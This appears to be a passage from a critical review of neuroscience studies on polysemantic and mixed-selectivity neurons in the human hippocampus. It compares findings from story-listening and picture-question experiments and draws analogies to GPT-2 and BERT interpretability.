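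Some of the most striking results come from predicted rather than recorded responses. The team fitted a regression that predicts a neuron's firing rate from 100 numbers describing a noun's meaning, taken from the language model GPT-2. They used it to predict responses to 50,000 nouns, most of which the patients can't have heard during the stories. The resulting maps show several separate peaks for each neuron. However, such a regression describes a neuron's preference as one direction in a 100-dimensional space, and nouns far along that direction can still differ in 99 other dimensions. Flattening the space into a two-dimensional map could easily separate these nouns into several peaks. The peaks are therefore convincing only if random directions produce fewer of them. This comparison matters because, in Bolukbasi and colleagues' experiments with BERT, random directions looked about as meaningful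 as the model's own coordinates.

The team also ran their analyses on simulated concept cells, each of which responded to very few concepts. The real neurons responded much more broadly and carried more information per word. This is good evidence that most of the recorded neurons weren't narrow concept cells, at least while the patients listened to stories. It is weaker evidence that they were polysemantic, because a neuron can respond broadly to a single feature. For example, a neuron whose firing rate rises with how emotional a word is would respond strongly to "funeral", "lottery" and "shark", whose meanings are far apart, and would be very different from a simulated concept cell. Comparing the real neurons with simulated neurons that each respond to one broad feature would be a more demanding test.

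In a separate analysis, the team compared three models of how each neuron's firing depended on a word and its context. The first used only the word, the second added a separate effect of the preceding words, and the third let the preceding words change how the neuron responded to the word's meaning. The third model predicted firing best for nearly every length of context they tried, and about a quarter of all the neurons showed significant tuning only in this model. Yan and Hayden call this interaction between context and meaning nonlinear mixed selectivity.

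The team uses "polysemanticity" for responses to several unrelated words and "mixed selectivity" for a response that depends on both word and context. The first involves several values of one variable and the second a combination of two variables, and the team needed different tests for each. Yan and Hayden blur this distinction when they describe sensitivity to context as one of the biggest benefits of polysemanticity. A neuron that responded to "dog" and "tax" in the same way in every story would be polysemantic but insensitive to context. Yan and Hayden also take polysemanticity as support for superposition, but as Shi and colleagues point out, feature directions that are rotated but don't overlap can also make neurons polysemantic.

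A neuron with a single meaning can still show an interaction between word and context. Suppose a neuron responds only to the idea of a riverside. It fires at 10 spikes per second for "bank" in a story about a river, at 2 for "bank" in a story about money, and at 2 for "loan" in either story. The interaction is 10 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 8, so the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity for word and context. But if the variable is the *sense* of the word, the neuron has pure selectivity, and it is also monosemantic.

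Neurons in the human brain may well track word senses. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* reports neurons in the prefrontal cortex that responded selectively to particular word meanings, depending on the sentence and not on the sound of the word. Language models seem to differ, at least in neurons that detect particular words. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* classifies 67.3% of such neurons in GPT-2 as blind to a word's sense and only 0.1% as selective for one sense. A researcher using polysemantic neurons in GPT-2 as a model for the hippocampus would have to check whether neurons in both respond to meanings, or whether those in one respond to meanings and those in the other to words.

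### Pictures and questions

In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) found far fewer neurons that combine an item with its context. They recorded 3,109 neurons in the hippocampus and nearby regions of 16 patients. In each trial, the patient read one of five questions, such as "Bigger?", then saw two of four pictures and chose the one that better answered the question. The researchers tested each neuron for an effect of the picture, an effect of the question and an interaction between the two, using a strict significance level of 0.1%. At that level, about three neurons should pass each test by chance.

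| Significant effects | Number of neurons |
|---|---|
| Picture only | 511 |
| Question only | 119 |
| Picture and question, without an interaction | 55 |
| An interaction, with or without the other effects | 50 |

One neuron with an interaction between picture and question responded to a picture of a train only when the question was which image was brighter. Another neuron, which had no interaction, responded to a picture of a biscuit whatever the question. Bausch and colleagues conclude that largely separate populations represent items and contexts, and that this helps people apply a memory of an item in new situations. The neurons with interactions make up 1.6% of the total. If mixed selectivity includes linear mixing, the 55 neurons with separate effects of picture and question also count, and the share roughly doubles but remains small, at 3.4%.

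The experiment was not designed to find polysemantic neurons, so its results are not evidence that such neurons are rare in the hippocampus. Someone who equated mixed selectivity with polysemanticity might read the results that way and conclude that they contradict Yan and Hayden. Each session used only four pictures, which the researchers had chosen because they evoked selective responses in an earlier screening. Suppose a neuron responds to one in every hundred concepts, and those concepts are unrelated. Over thousands of concepts, it would have dozens of triggers. But if one of the four pictures activates it, the chance that at least one of the other three also does is only about 3%, so it would almost always seem to respond to one thing. The early evidence for concept cells came from larger sets of pictures, but even a hundred pictures would often reveal only one or two of this neuron's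 triggers.

The two studies do differ about mixed selectivity. Yan and Hayden report that a quarter of neurons showed tuning only in a model with an interaction, while Bausch and colleagues found interactions in 1.6% of neurons, or 2.3% in the hippocampus. The strict significance level can't explain the whole gap, because the interaction was weak on average across all the neurons that Bausch and colleagues recorded, whether or not they passed a test. Its average size was 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.034 after the researchers shuffled the labels. The average for the picture was 0.114, also compared with 0.034 after shuffling.

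Differences between the tasks may explain more of the difference in results. Yan and Hayden suggest that isolated items favour dedicated neurons, while natural speech, which presents thousands of concepts in quick succession, favours polysemantic ones. "Context" also means different things in the two experiments. In the stories, preceding words can change what "bank" refers to, but in the other experiment the question "Bigger?" doesn't change what a biscuit is. If some hippocampal neurons respond to the sense of a word, their responses would interact with context in the stories but not with the questions, even if the neurons worked the same way in both experiments.
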